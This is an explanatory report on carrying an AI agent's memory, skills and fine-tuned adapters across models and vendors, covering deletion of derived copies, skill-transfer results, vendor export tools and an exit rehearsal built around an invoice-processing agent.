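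A company that adopts such a layer also becomes dependent on it. Relational databases are fairly easy to exchange because they all accept the query language SQL, but Jayaram and colleagues point out that agent memory has no equivalent. *MemTools* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers a partial substitute. Each component declares which data fields it needs and which it supplies, and the software rejects combinations in which a field is missing. These mismatches turned up at every stage, from reading in the data (37% of failures) to storage (20%) and search (24%). One system that combined parts from two designs succeeded on 43.28% of household tasks in a simulated environment, compared with 40.30% for one of the original designs. If the test used the environment's usual 134 tasks, the difference is four tasks, which shows that mixing can work but not that it is better.

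Such a check covers only structure. Two components may both have a "date" field, which means the invoice date in one and the date of the note in the other. The software would accept the combination, and the agent would apply Harlow's tolerance from the wrong day.

Jayaram and colleagues also argue against a memory that only grows, and want the layer to reconcile each new entry with the old ones. A store that never merges or replaces anything fills up with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, which crowd out the useful entries. Yehia and colleagues, however, found no improvement from an optional step that merged duplicates and marked replaced versions. The two positions are compatible if the cleaning applies only to the working notes. The company can then rewrite any note that a mistaken merge damages. Jayaram and colleagues themselves keep the full original behind each summary, and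 they allow updates to facts but not to records of past events.

### What it costs to keep everything

Disk space is hardly an obstacle. A history of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, took up less than 2 megabytes in *MIGRO* and about 125 megabytes in Mem0. But *MIGRO*'s most compact archives use a language model to predict the text, and reading them back requires the same model version, numerical precision and batch settings, which makes them a poor fit for memory meant to outlive the model. In the paper's comparison, the full set of compression methods saved only 9% more than the system's older lossless format, so a company is better off keeping its archive as ordinary text with ordinary compression.

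Deletion is the harder problem, because agents copy information into other records. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and saves a separate fact, and a week later it writes a profile from the summary. If Alice asks it to forget her message, the code may survive in all three, as well as in the search index and last night's backup. In their test, an attacker with access to all the files recovered 70 of 71 "forgotten" secrets after ordinary deletion. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original message left the copy in the summary about as recoverable as if nobody had deleted anything.

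According to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), ChatGPT had a leakage rate of 26.7% in one test after users had deleted all their memories, and the leaked information included health histories. The rates for Claude and Gemini were below 1%. A complete archive that a company builds itself may be worse at forgetting than any of these. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that a simple raw store only adds messages, so asking the agent to forget something has no effect. *MIGRO* doesn't implement deletion either.

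Ameur and colleagues propose encrypting every memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes the summary, the fact and the profile unreadable at once, including the copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. The attacker then recovered none of the secrets. The price is that innocent notes disappear as well. If a model wrote a note from *f* messages and the company deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the note survives with probability

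(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on four messages has a 4% chance of being destroyed, and a note based on 130 messages has a 73% chance. The measured losses were close to this, at 3.8% of notes when the model worked from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarized whole sessions with earlier summaries in view. The notes from four messages also led to better answers.

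Raw history also helps with deletion, because the model can rewrite the lost notes from the messages that remain. This takes one model call per affected session or window. A company with only the summaries would have to either keep Alice's door code or lose the whole summary. Discarding the originals therefore reduces the amount of personal data stored but makes it harder to remove personal details from what is left.

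Encryption can't erase copies that left the system before the request. These copies include any memory exports, such as the one the manufacturer gives a prospective vendor for a replacement drill. The IT administrator should therefore keep a list of exports and, when the drill ends, have each recipient confirm that it has deleted its copy.

A full archive is also the most attractive target for a thief. The invoice agent's notes on Harlow might embarrass the company, but its mailbox contains bank details, salary queries and complaints about named employees. Keeping the archive separate from the agent's everyday memory limits the damage, although the agent then can't search it for every question. The manufacturer could let the agent search supplier correspondence and open the rest only for a rebuild or an audit. It should also set a date for deleting old material and have someone check first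 whether any current rule depends on it. Once the material is deleted, the company won't be able to answer some questions about the past.

### Choosing by kind of knowledge

A single form of storage is unlikely to suit everything the invoice agent knows. Supplier terms fit into slots, and adding start and end dates keeps a new value from overwriting the old one, as happened with the budget. For example, a slot can record that Harlow's tolerance is 2% until June and 3% from then on. Open tasks need a current status that anyone can see, because working out the order of events from a long history is one of the things these systems do worst. On *MIGRO*'s longest histories, systems scored 37 on questions about the order of events and 67 on questions that asked for a single piece of information.

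| Kind of knowledge | Main form | What to keep with it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as Harlow's tolerance | Entries in a fixed structure, with start and end dates | A link to the source and a free-text field for conditions, such as "alloy surcharges only" | A fact with no slot stays out |
| Decisions and their reasons, such as why the company accepted 3% | Whole documents with date and author, never overwritten | The reason and the decision it replaces, in the same document | The search misses the document, or nobody wrote the reason down |
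| Open tasks, such as the disputed credit note | An entry in the company's own task or accounting system, with status, next step and person responsible | A link to the full correspondence | The agent updates its own notes but not the entry |
| Sensitive data, such as bank details | The system that already controls access to it; the agent keeps only a reference | A deletion date, a separate encryption key and a list of exports | Copies survive in summaries, indexes and backups |

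## Moving learned methods and preferences

Over a year, the invoice agent also learns methods, such as how to split a combined invoice, which checks to run first, and when to interrupt Ines about a doubtful case. These are harder to move than facts. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, facts went missing mostly because the old model's notes omitted them. A method can fail even when it is transferred in full, because whether it works depends on the model that follows it.

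An outdated workaround can make a new model perform worse. For example, an old model that lost its place in long invoices might have written a note to process them in batches of ten lines. A new model that reads 200 lines without trouble may do worse if it follows the note, because the discount at the foot of the invoice is now in a different batch from the lines it applies to. Methods can also lack steps that the old model didn't need. If it read scanned tables well, its methods won't include a step for checking the figures, which a model that reads them badly may need. A method that relies on a particular search function also fails in a harness without that function.

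The new model usually can't tell which steps suit the job and which suited its predecessor. *Learning to Remember* warns that stored procedures don't include the evidence that justified them, so a shortcut that happened to work can be kept as a general skill. Bad methods are also more dangerous than bad facts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that a model can weigh a recalled fact as evidence, whereas a recalled skill is an action. If a note gives the wrong tolerance for Harlow, the model may notice that it conflicts with a recent email, but a stored script will post the entry without checking for a conflict.

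### When borrowed methods do harm

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had small open models solve mathematics and programming problems and turned each model's attempts into a memory of general methods. They then gave two of the models the memory of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The figures are averages over four sets of problems.

| Model | No memory | Own memory | Larger model's memory | Contrasted memory |
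|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 53.9% |

Both models did worse with the larger model's methods than with none. For Qwen2.5-7B, *v*, the share of the memory's value that transfers, is (55.0 − 57.1) / (59.8 − 57.1), or about −78%, but retained performance is 55.0 / 59.8, or 92%. A company that looked only at retained performance might think the transfer had succeeded and keep methods that it would do better to delete.

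Chang and colleagues attribute this to each attempt mixing what the task requires with the habits of the model that made it. Two models attempting the same task face the same requirements but have different habits, so comparing their attempts should help separate the requirements from the habits. Their system, which produced the results in the last column, works in four steps.

1. Several models attempt the same problem, and a program checks their answers.
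2. The software picks a preferred attempt. This is the strongest model's, unless that model failed and another succeeded.
3. A model compares the preferred attempt with each of the others and writes rules that say what to do and what to avoid. In one case, the worse attempt had treated dependent events as independent, and the rule warns against that.
4. The software labels each rule with the type of problem and the two models compared. A model later receives only rules that fit the type of problem and came from a comparison it took part in.

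Part of the improvement comes from comparing attempts, even when both are from the same model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 67.5% with rules drawn from two of its own attempts at each problem, though Llama did no better with such rules than with its ordinary memory. Because of the fourth step, an organization also can't simply give the rules to a new model. Chang and colleagues doubt that memory can be equally useful to every model, because models fail in different ways.

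The manufacturer already has most of what this method needs. Its logs contain the old agent's attempts, the corrected ledger contains the answers, and the new model can work through the same invoices in a day or so. These invoices should be different from those in the replacement drill, or the drill will test the new model on cases it has already studied.

### Whose experience it was, and who wrote it up

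An earlier experiment seems to show that methods move easily. In *From Experience to Strategy*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a graph that links past questions to the steps an agent took and to general principles about which steps work. GPT-4o built one version and Gemini 2.5 Pro built another. Two small models then used each version to answer questions from seven collections.

| Model | No memory | GPT-4o's graph | Gemini's graph |
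|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 35.1% | 35.7% |

Changing the model that built the graph made less than a point of difference. However, a Qwen3 model had made the original attempts, and GPT-4o or Gemini only analyzed them, so the experience came from the same family of models that later used it. In Chang and colleagues' failed transfers, the experience came from another model. When they kept the attempts the same and changed only the model that wrote up the comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 63.4% and 74.4% on one set of programming problems, compared with 42.7% with no memory. Which model made the attempts therefore seems to matter more than which model wrote up the method learned from them.

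Two other features of Xia and colleagues' system may have helped. It translated every attempt into a fixed set of steps, such as planning, using a tool and analyzing the result, which leaves little room for one model's quirks. It also tried questions with and without a principle and gave more weight to the principles that improved the answers. The answers got clearly worse when the researchers turned off this weighting, but that test doesn't show whether the weighting also makes a graph easier to move between models.

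*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev et al., 2026) tested methods for office work on 382 tasks from six jobs in technology companies. Skills based on the attempts of several models scored 73.1%, while skills based on a single model's attempts scored between 36.0% and 59.4%. Skills based on weaker models' attempts transferred better than those based on stronger models' attempts, perhaps because the weaker models' attempts contained more mistakes to learn from.

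*Work2Skill* (2026) seems to contradict this, since skills written by GPT-5.5 beat those written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, whichever of the two used them. But both models were only writing up the experience of people working at a screen, so a weak model can still be a good source of experience even if it writes poor skills.

The range of cases an agent has practiced on also affects how well its methods transfer. Belikova and colleagues had four programs revise a skill for making presentations. The revised skills scored 57–65% on new tasks after practice on one task, and 79–88% after practice on up to five. There were only three new tasks, so the exact figures mean little. In another comparison, one system's revisions raised its score on the task it had practiced by 14.9 points but lowered its score on new tasks by 2.7. An agent's steady improvement on familiar invoices is therefore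 weak evidence that its methods will work elsewhere.

Even with the same model, a method can fail in a different job. Belikova and colleagues refined a skill for reading PDF files separately for project managers, who need summaries, and for data scientists, who need to extract data. The two versions raised scores in their own jobs by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but swapping them lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. If the manufacturer copies the invoice agent's way of reading invoices to an agent that reviews suppliers, it should test the result as it would test a new model.

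### Instruction files and skill folders

Organizations usually move written methods in one of two forms. The first is an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Many coding agents, for instance, look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers put things like the commands for running tests. Instruction files suit short rules that always apply, such as the controller's wish for one message a day.

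Longer procedures fit better in a skill, a folder that holds instructions, scripts and other files for one kind of job. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which a file called SKILL.md gives the skill's name, a short description, the steps to follow and when they apply. The agent can load the full text only when a job needs it, so the procedure for combined invoices takes up no space in the agent's context on days without any.

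Any model can read these files, and there is good evidence that a skill written by one model often helps another. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) found that skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2's success rate was about 30% with no skills, 65.0% with Claude's and 69.8% with its own, so Claude's skills produced roughly 88% of the gain that its own did. A model can even do better with another model's skill than with its own. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-9B completed 63.4% of simulated household tasks with its own skill and 70.2% with one from a larger model.

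Transfers fail often enough to matter, though. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 transfers between different models. In 42% of them the receiving model gained more than five points, but in 30% it did worse than with no skill. *OpenSkill* (2026) compared three methods of producing skills with Opus 4.6 by giving the skills to four weaker models. Skills from one method led to worse results than no skills, so a skill written by a stronger model doesn't always help a weaker one.

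*SkillOpt* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate *v*. Its software revises a skill repeatedly and keeps only revisions that raise the score on a separate set of tasks. The researchers moved finished skills from GPT-5.4 to two smaller models. They also moved skills between two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using GPT-5.5 in both.

| Move | Tasks | No skill | Skill developed in place | Skill moved | *v* |
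|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Mathematics | 14.7% | 32.8% | 19.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Mathematics | 23.2% | 27.2% | 28.8% | 140% |
| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 102% |
| Claude Code to Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5% | 85.0% | 71.1% | 76% |
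| Codex to Claude Code | Mathematics | 40.8% | 56.5% | 42.4% | 10% |
| Claude Code to Codex | Mathematics | 35.2% | 78.4% | 48.0% | 30% |

Every move helped, but the share of a skill's value that carried over ranged from 10% to 140%. I would not try to predict that share for a new case. The last four rows matter to a company that changes vendors but keeps its model, because changing only the harness could remove 90% of a skill's value.

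Instructions written by people can also help one model and hurt another. In the same study, an expert's skill for household tasks raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 56.7%. On average, though, curated skills help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark on which they raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills that models generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Most of the automated systems that produced good skills tested each candidate before accepting it, which may explain their better results.

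Recording why a skill exists also helps. Tang and colleagues' system keeps the original attempts unchanged, logs the revisions it rejected, and adds a second file to each skill's folder that links the skill to the problems that prompted it. From such a file, the manufacturer's staff could see that the ten-line rule dates from a week when the old model kept losing its place, and try the new model without the rule.

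### Preferences held in weights

Some habits never become text. If a vendor trains a model further on the manufacturer's past entries, the model may choose the right ledger account without any note that says how. The vendor often stores the result of such training as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. In the common type called LoRA, a layer of the model with weights *W* (a table of *d* by *k* numbers) becomes

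*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a table of *d* by *r* numbers, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the adapter has about 66,000 numbers for a layer of 16.8 million.

An adapter trained for one model doesn't work on another. Its matrices are often the wrong size. Even when the sizes match, the adapter corrects one set of weights, and the weights in the same positions in another model do something different.

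The usual answer is to retrain on the original examples, as PayPal does. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for when those examples are gone, for instance because a cloud provider wasn't allowed to keep its customers' data. While the data still exist, the provider trains a second small model to distinguish real examples from generated ones. Later, the new model reads five saved examples and generates more like them, and this filter discards those that don't resemble the real data. The old model, with its adapter, answers the rest, and the provider trains a new adapter on those answers.

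On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B with its adapter scored 43.3%. The larger Llama-2-13B scored 37.9% without an adapter and 43.4% with the transferred one. It scored 42.0% when the transfer skipped the filter and 39.8% when it used only the five examples. A second transfer, on to Gemma-7B, caused no further loss. Wang and colleagues call the method lossless because the new model with the transferred adapter did at least as well as both the old model with its adapter and the new model without one. Their main comparisons don't include a new adapter trained on the original data, which would be a more demanding standard.

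The method works only if the old model is still running and someone trained the filter before deleting the data, two requirements a company could easily miss. It also transfers only what the generated examples cover. If none of the five sample invoices has an alloy surcharge, the new model is unlikely to invent one, so the old model's way of handling surcharges won't be passed on. In one of the reasoning tasks, the new model generated some questions with no correct answer, and results improved by 13% when it saw 15 real examples instead of five. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to transfer between different models without any data. For the manufacturer, the cheapest precaution is to keep its corrected ledger entries with the invoices they belong to, so that it can use them to retrain any model that allows it.

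### Sorting the invoice agent's habits

Like Ines, the agent has tacit knowledge, and the company can measure how much. It asks the old agent to write down how it chooses ledger accounts, then gives the new model that text and 200 old invoices. Suppose the old agent gets 92% of the invoices right and the new model, following the text, gets 80%. With 30 worked examples added, the new model gets 89%. The examples then make up nine of the 12 points lost with the written rules alone, and the other three are still unexplained. The old agent may also describe its own method incorrectly, which is another reason to test the text before relying on it.

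Examples are much easier to get from an agent than from a clerk. The old agent can process a thousand past invoices in an afternoon, and staff can correct the results and save them as examples. For methods that only people know, *Work2Skill* suggests recording people as they work. Skills drawn from people's on-screen work helped both models tested on 64 computer tasks. The company could therefore record Ines settling a disputed invoice and have a model write the first draft of the procedure.

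| Habit | How to carry it over | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One message to the controller at the end of the day | A rule in the instruction file | See whether the message arrives |
| Splitting a combined invoice | A skill with steps, a script and two worked invoices | Run old combined invoices |
| Choosing an account for unusual repairs | Past invoices with the clerks' corrections | Compare with the ledger |
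| How firmly to chase a late credit note | Past emails that staff approved | A clerk compares drafts without knowing which agent wrote them |
| Account choices trained into the weights | Training again on the corrected ledger | Compare with the ledger |
| Working in batches of ten lines | Leave it out at first | Restore it if long invoices go wrong |
| Knowing which of its own readings to double-check | The new agent has to relearn it | Track its errors by type |

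The first two habits can be written as rules because someone can state the correct behavior. The choice of account and the tone of an email depend on many small details, and a rule that listed them would either miss cases or become too long to maintain. Examples preserve those details, although the new model may generalize from them differently.

The old agent's double-checks are based on its own errors. If it often confused freight charges with surcharges, its notes will include a reminder to check for that mistake, but the new agent may have trouble with credit notes instead. The new agent's wrong entries in the replacement drill are the first evidence of what it needs to check.

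Even if the inherited memory helps overall in the drill, some of its methods may do harm. Testing 40 methods one by one would take too long, so the company can remove them in groups and look more closely at any group whose removal improves the results.

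## What today's products let a customer export and import

The replacement drill assumes that the manufacturer can move the old agent's memory from one vendor's product to another's. How hard that is depends on the products. The best-known transfer tools are for individuals switching chatbots, and they work by copy and paste.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant, which replies with a list of what it remembers. The user then pastes that list into Claude's settings. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same procedure for Gemini, which also accepts past chats as a ZIP file. Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* still recommended using both methods in November 2026. Gemini's import tool does not connect directly to other chatbots, as Android Authority's *Gemini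 launches memory and chat import feature* pointed out at its launch, so users have to move everything by hand. ChatGPT and Claude both let individual users download their conversations.

Anthropic's advertisement *Switch to Claude without starting over* offers to import "what matters in under a minute". The company's help page, however, calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate them.

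### One transfer, step by step

Suppose Ines moves from a personal ChatGPT account to Claude. Two years ago she told ChatGPT to keep her emails to suppliers under 120 words, except those to Harlow, which wants every invoice number listed.

The first loss can occur before ChatGPT writes anything. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, but it doesn't retain every detail and uses what seems relevant to the request. A request to list everything doesn't name a subject, so ChatGPT may leave out the Harlow exception. Ines could open the memory summary in the settings instead, but that high-level view may also omit details.

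ChatGPT then writes the list. The instructions in Anthropic's prompt are to keep the user's own words where possible, to date each entry if possible, and not to summarize, group or omit anything. A model can fail to follow any of these, for example by shortening the rule to "prefers short emails to suppliers" or making up a plausible date for an entry that has none. DeepakNess (2026), a blogger who ran the prompt in Gemini, got entries such as "You use n8n for automation (asked for help with expressions)". n8n is a program that automates office tasks. Gemini inferred this entry from a question, and might have written the same one for someone asking on behalf of a colleague. The prompt ends with a request for the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but a model can't check this if it can't see its whole memory store.

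Once Ines pastes the list, Claude selects the key information and stores it as separate entries, so a second model edits what the first one wrote. Anthropic designed Claude's memory for work, and it may drop personal details. A note that Ines can't take calls on Thursday afternoons because she collects her daughter might disappear, although it affects her work. As a hypothetical example, if each model kept 90% of the details it received, 81% would arrive. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives a real figure on its help page. Ines can read the new entries in Claude's settings, which is more reliable than asking Claude what it has learned.

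Moving the chats themselves avoids the rewriting. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export can take seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. Gemini accepts up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes. But the chats may not contain everything in memory, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately and keeps them when the user deletes the chats they came from. If Ines deleted the chat about Harlow, it won't be in the ZIP. OpenAI says only that the ZIP contains chat history and "other relevant account data", which may not include saved memories, so she should transfer both the list and the chats.

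An interrupted import can leave some chats incomplete, and Google advises deleting the import and starting again. Uploading a newer ZIP overwrites chats from an earlier one, and Google doesn't say what happens to messages the user has since added to them. In other cases, the new assistant can open the old chats but doesn't remember them. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* tells users to upload an exported conversation to a new chat, where it can be used as reference in that chat only.

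Even a perfect transfer of memory and chats would leave much of Ines's setup behind:

- **Projects.** Anthropic's prompt asks about projects as topics, so Claude may learn that Ines is chasing late credit notes, but it won't receive the project with its grouped chats and instructions.
- **Files.** A description of a spreadsheet may arrive in the list, but Ines has to upload the spreadsheet again.
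- **Custom agents.** Someone has to rebuild their instructions, tools and schedules in the new product.
- **Permissions.** Ines has to connect her mailbox and calendar again, which is as it should be.

### What business platforms offer

These tools are of little use to an organization. As of April 2026, Gemini's import required a personal account and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Claude's import works on business plans, but it moves only one person's memory at a time. OpenAI offers no self-service export in Business or Enterprise workspaces and refers members to the workspace owner.

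In ChatGPT Business, memories belong to one account and nobody can transfer them to another user in the same workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. When an employee retires, their successor can't take over what ChatGPT has learned from them, even though the vendor, model and employer stay the same.

For agents, the main documents are OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Anthropic's reference pages *Memory Stores* and *Memories*, Microsoft's questions and answers on Copilot memory, and AWS's *ListMemoryRecords*, which covers Amazon's memory service for agents. In the table, "not stated" means that the vendor's documentation does not address the point, and "not checked" means that the documentation was not checked on that point for this comparison.

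| Product | Where the memory is | What an administrator can do | Form | When the contract ends | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, assistant memory | Each member's account | Turn memory on or off for everyone; no self-service export | Not stated | Data stays while the workspace is inactive; deleting the workspace deletes it | Undated, after August 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, workspace agents | The ChatGPT workspace, separately for each user or Slack channel | Export logs of memory activity and read each agent's configuration; editing memory not stated | JSONL log files | Not checked | April 2026 |
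| Claude Managed Agents | Memory stores on Anthropic's platform | List, read, add and export memories; delete whole stores | Files | Not checked | Test version of July 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, assistant memory | A hidden folder in each user's Exchange mailbox | Search, export and delete; editing not stated | Mailbox items | Not checked | Undated, preview |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory | A memory resource in the customer's AWS account | List, add and delete records; receive a copy of every change | JSON records | Not checked | March 2026 for the copying of changes |
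| Google's business agents | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Salesforce's agents | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Amazon documents the most complete options for both export and import. A program can request up to 100 records at a time, each with its content, creation date and labels. AWS's *MemoryRecordCreateInput* describes how customers can write records directly, which lets them load memory from another system. Since March 2026, customers can also have the service send each new or changed record to a data stream they control, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (2026). A company that saves this stream will already have an up-to-date copy if it decides to leave.

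An export could still miss data in two ways. Every listing request has to name a namespace, a label that works like a folder, so a script that requests only the supplier namespace will miss the staff preferences without reporting an error. In AWS's own setup example, the raw events also expire after 30 days, so a customer who copies the example will have only the extracted records for anything older.

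OpenAI gives administrators a lot of information about workspace agents, the shared agents it launched in April 2026, but much less that another product could load. Its Compliance API provides each agent's full configuration, every change to it and a trace of every run. The logs also show when an agent read, wrote or deleted a memory, but OpenAI describes this data as "memory paths/actions", which leaves open whether the logs include the text. An auditor could use an entry showing that the agent changed its Harlow file on 14 June, but a successor agent would need the file's contents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how to duplicate an agent, restore an earlier version or delete it permanently, but describes no way to export one. The configuration should at least help with rebuilding the agent.

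OpenAI keeps these logs for only 30 days and tells customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. A company that starts downloading only when it gives notice that it is leaving will have one month of history from an agent that has worked for a year. Only Enterprise and Edu customers can get the logs, although Business customers can use the same agents.

Administrators can easily reach the memory of Microsoft's Copilot by searching mailboxes with the tools they use for legal requests. The memories share an item type with the user's contacts, so an export of that type includes both, and the administrator has to pick out the folder called CopilotMemory. Custom instructions don't appear in the search, and each user has to export them by hand. The audit log doesn't record changes to memory.

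Microsoft's deletion rules could also leave a memory as the only copy of the information it holds. If an administrator sets Copilot chats to expire after three months, the memories drawn from them remain, but nobody can check those memories against the original chats or rebuild them from those chats. Microsoft is developing retention and version controls for Copilot memory, according to an August roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). These rules and controls may not apply to other Microsoft products, such as the Payables Agent.

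What happens when a contract ends is clearest for ChatGPT Business. A customer who cancels keeps access until the end of the billing period. OpenAI then retains the conversations and memories, and the customer can regain access by reactivating the workspace. A company that didn't save something before leaving may therefore have to resubscribe to find it, and may still have to copy the memories by hand because there is no self-service export. Customers of other products have to check their own contracts and any law that requires the vendor to hand over data.

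### Whether the provider should hold the memory

The Mozilla.ai blog post *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* argues that when a provider handles memory inside its own service, developers can't easily query, edit, filter or export individual facts. This claim is too broad to describe the whole market, because Amazon and Anthropic both let developers retrieve individual memories. It better describes ChatGPT, which shows even the user a summary that may be incomplete.

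The article is more convincing about a model's hidden working state. During a long task, OpenAI's service can carry the model's reasoning from one step to the next and compress earlier parts of the conversation into an encrypted block. The customer can store the block and send it back to OpenAI, but can't read it or convert it for another model. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their equivalents. If the manufacturer changed vendors partway through the Harlow dispute, the new agent could receive the correspondence and any written conclusions, but it would have to work out the rest again. The manufacturer should have the old agent finish its open tasks, or write up where each one stands, before the switch.

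That hidden state also makes agents work better. Mozilla.ai reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on both features, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. The test's organizers exclude such provider-specific settings from their verified scores to keep them comparable, but a company has no reason to give up the improvement in its own work. Mozilla.ai, which is building a rival product, recommends treating the provider's state as a temporary aid and keeping the authoritative record elsewhere, possibly in one of the neutral file formats that several groups have proposed.

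Providers also argue that integration saves work. In OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling says that the hard part of building an agent is the integrations, memory and user experience, not the model. A sales consultant there built an agent without an engineering team, and it took over research that had taken sales staff five to six hours a week. This is a customer's account in a product launch, but it is plausible, and a small manufacturer may have no engineers who could build a memory system. Anthropic argues on the basis of quality. It says that it tunes its built-in memory on internal tests of long-running agents and that agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already have.

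The security argument for built-in memory is mixed. Copilot's memories get the same encryption and access rules as the rest of the mailbox, and OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval by default before they change anything in a connected app. A company that builds its own memory store has to set up such protections itself. But built-in memory can have weaker contractual protection than the product around it. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT's improved memory from its agreement covering patient data and tells healthcare customers not to enter such data when using it.

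OpenAI advertises Frontier, its platform for running agents across a company, as a way to build "durable institutional memory over time". Buyers should ask whether they can keep that memory after the contract ends.

### An exit rehearsal

A company can check whether its agents' memory can be moved to another system at all by rehearsing its exit while it is still a customer. This rehearsal needs no test invoices and should come before the replacement drill, which measures how well a new model works with the old memory.

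The IT administrator first adds ten test notes about invented suppliers to the invoice agent's store. The notes should contain details that transfers tend to damage: an exception to a rule, a value that changed on a known date, a name with accents, an amount with cents, and one very long entry. Because the administrator knows the exact text of each note, any change will be obvious.

The administrator then exports the memory through the route the company would use if it were really leaving, and records who had to approve the export, how long it took and what was missing. Switching memory off to keep it from changing during the export is risky because doing so can delete data. In ChatGPT Business, turning memory off for the workspace deletes the members' saved memories. In Copilot, the same step leaves saved memories in place but, after 30 days, deletes details drawn from chat history.

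The administrator then loads the export into a trial account with another vendor and counts the records at each stage. The result might look like this:

| Stage | Supplier notes | Staff preferences | Open tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old store | 2,180 | 130 | 40 | 2,350 |
| Export file | 2,180 | 0 | 40 | 2,220 |
| New store | 2,142 | 0 | 40 | 2,182 |

The export missed every staff preference, probably because the script left out a namespace. The new system rejected 38 supplier notes, perhaps because they were too long. Someone who saw only a single total, with 93% of the records arriving, might not have looked for either problem.

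Matching record counts don't prove that the contents match. If the new product accepts records unchanged, a program can compare every one with its original. If a model rewrites them on arrival, a clerk has to compare a random sample with the originals, checking amounts, dates, conditions and sources. If she checks 100 records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in 20 ((1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05). In a store of 2,182 records, that would be about 65 damaged records. She should therefore also check every item that the inventory listed as having no other copy, starting with Harlow's 3%.

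Some products give the administrator no list to count. The only route may then be to ask the assistant what it remembers, but the administrator can ask twice, in separate chats, and compare the answers. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first answer has *n*₁ entries, the second has *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

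*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

With lists of 180 and 170 entries and 153 in common, *N* is 200, so the first list is missing about 20. The real number missing is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the two answers omit items independently. A model tends to omit the same items each time.

After the count, the administrator asks the new agent about the ten test suppliers, because a record can reach the store without the agent finding it. Comparing its answers with the old agent's may take some manual work. For example, OpenAI's interface for starting a workspace agent from another program doesn't return the agent's answer. After the rehearsal, the administrator removes the test notes from both systems and deletes the trial copy.

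An export that works in a rehearsal may fail later, because vendors change their export methods. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI introduced a new system for exporting conversation logs and gave customers until 5 June to move off the old one. A script that worked in a company's January rehearsal could have stopped working by the summer if the company hadn't updated it.

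## Open formats proposed for agent memory

A shared file format would spare the manufacturer much of the work in its exit rehearsal. Without one, every pair of products needs a converter in each direction, so six products need 30 converters. A shared format reduces that to 12 programs, an exporter and an importer for each product, and a vendor that changes its export method breaks one program instead of five. Contacts and calendars have had shared formats for decades. Several people and companies have proposed formats for agent memory, most of them in 2026, but none is widely used yet.

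### What a successor needs besides the text

Suppose the new invoice agent receives only the sentence "Harlow invoices may exceed the purchase order by 3%". It can apply the rule but will sometimes apply it wrongly. A useful format has to include six things.

| What the file carries | Example from the invoice agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Up to 3% above the purchase order, for alloy surcharges only | The agent also accepts unexplained overcharges |
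| Source | Harlow's June email and the controller's approval | Nobody can show an auditor where the rule came from |
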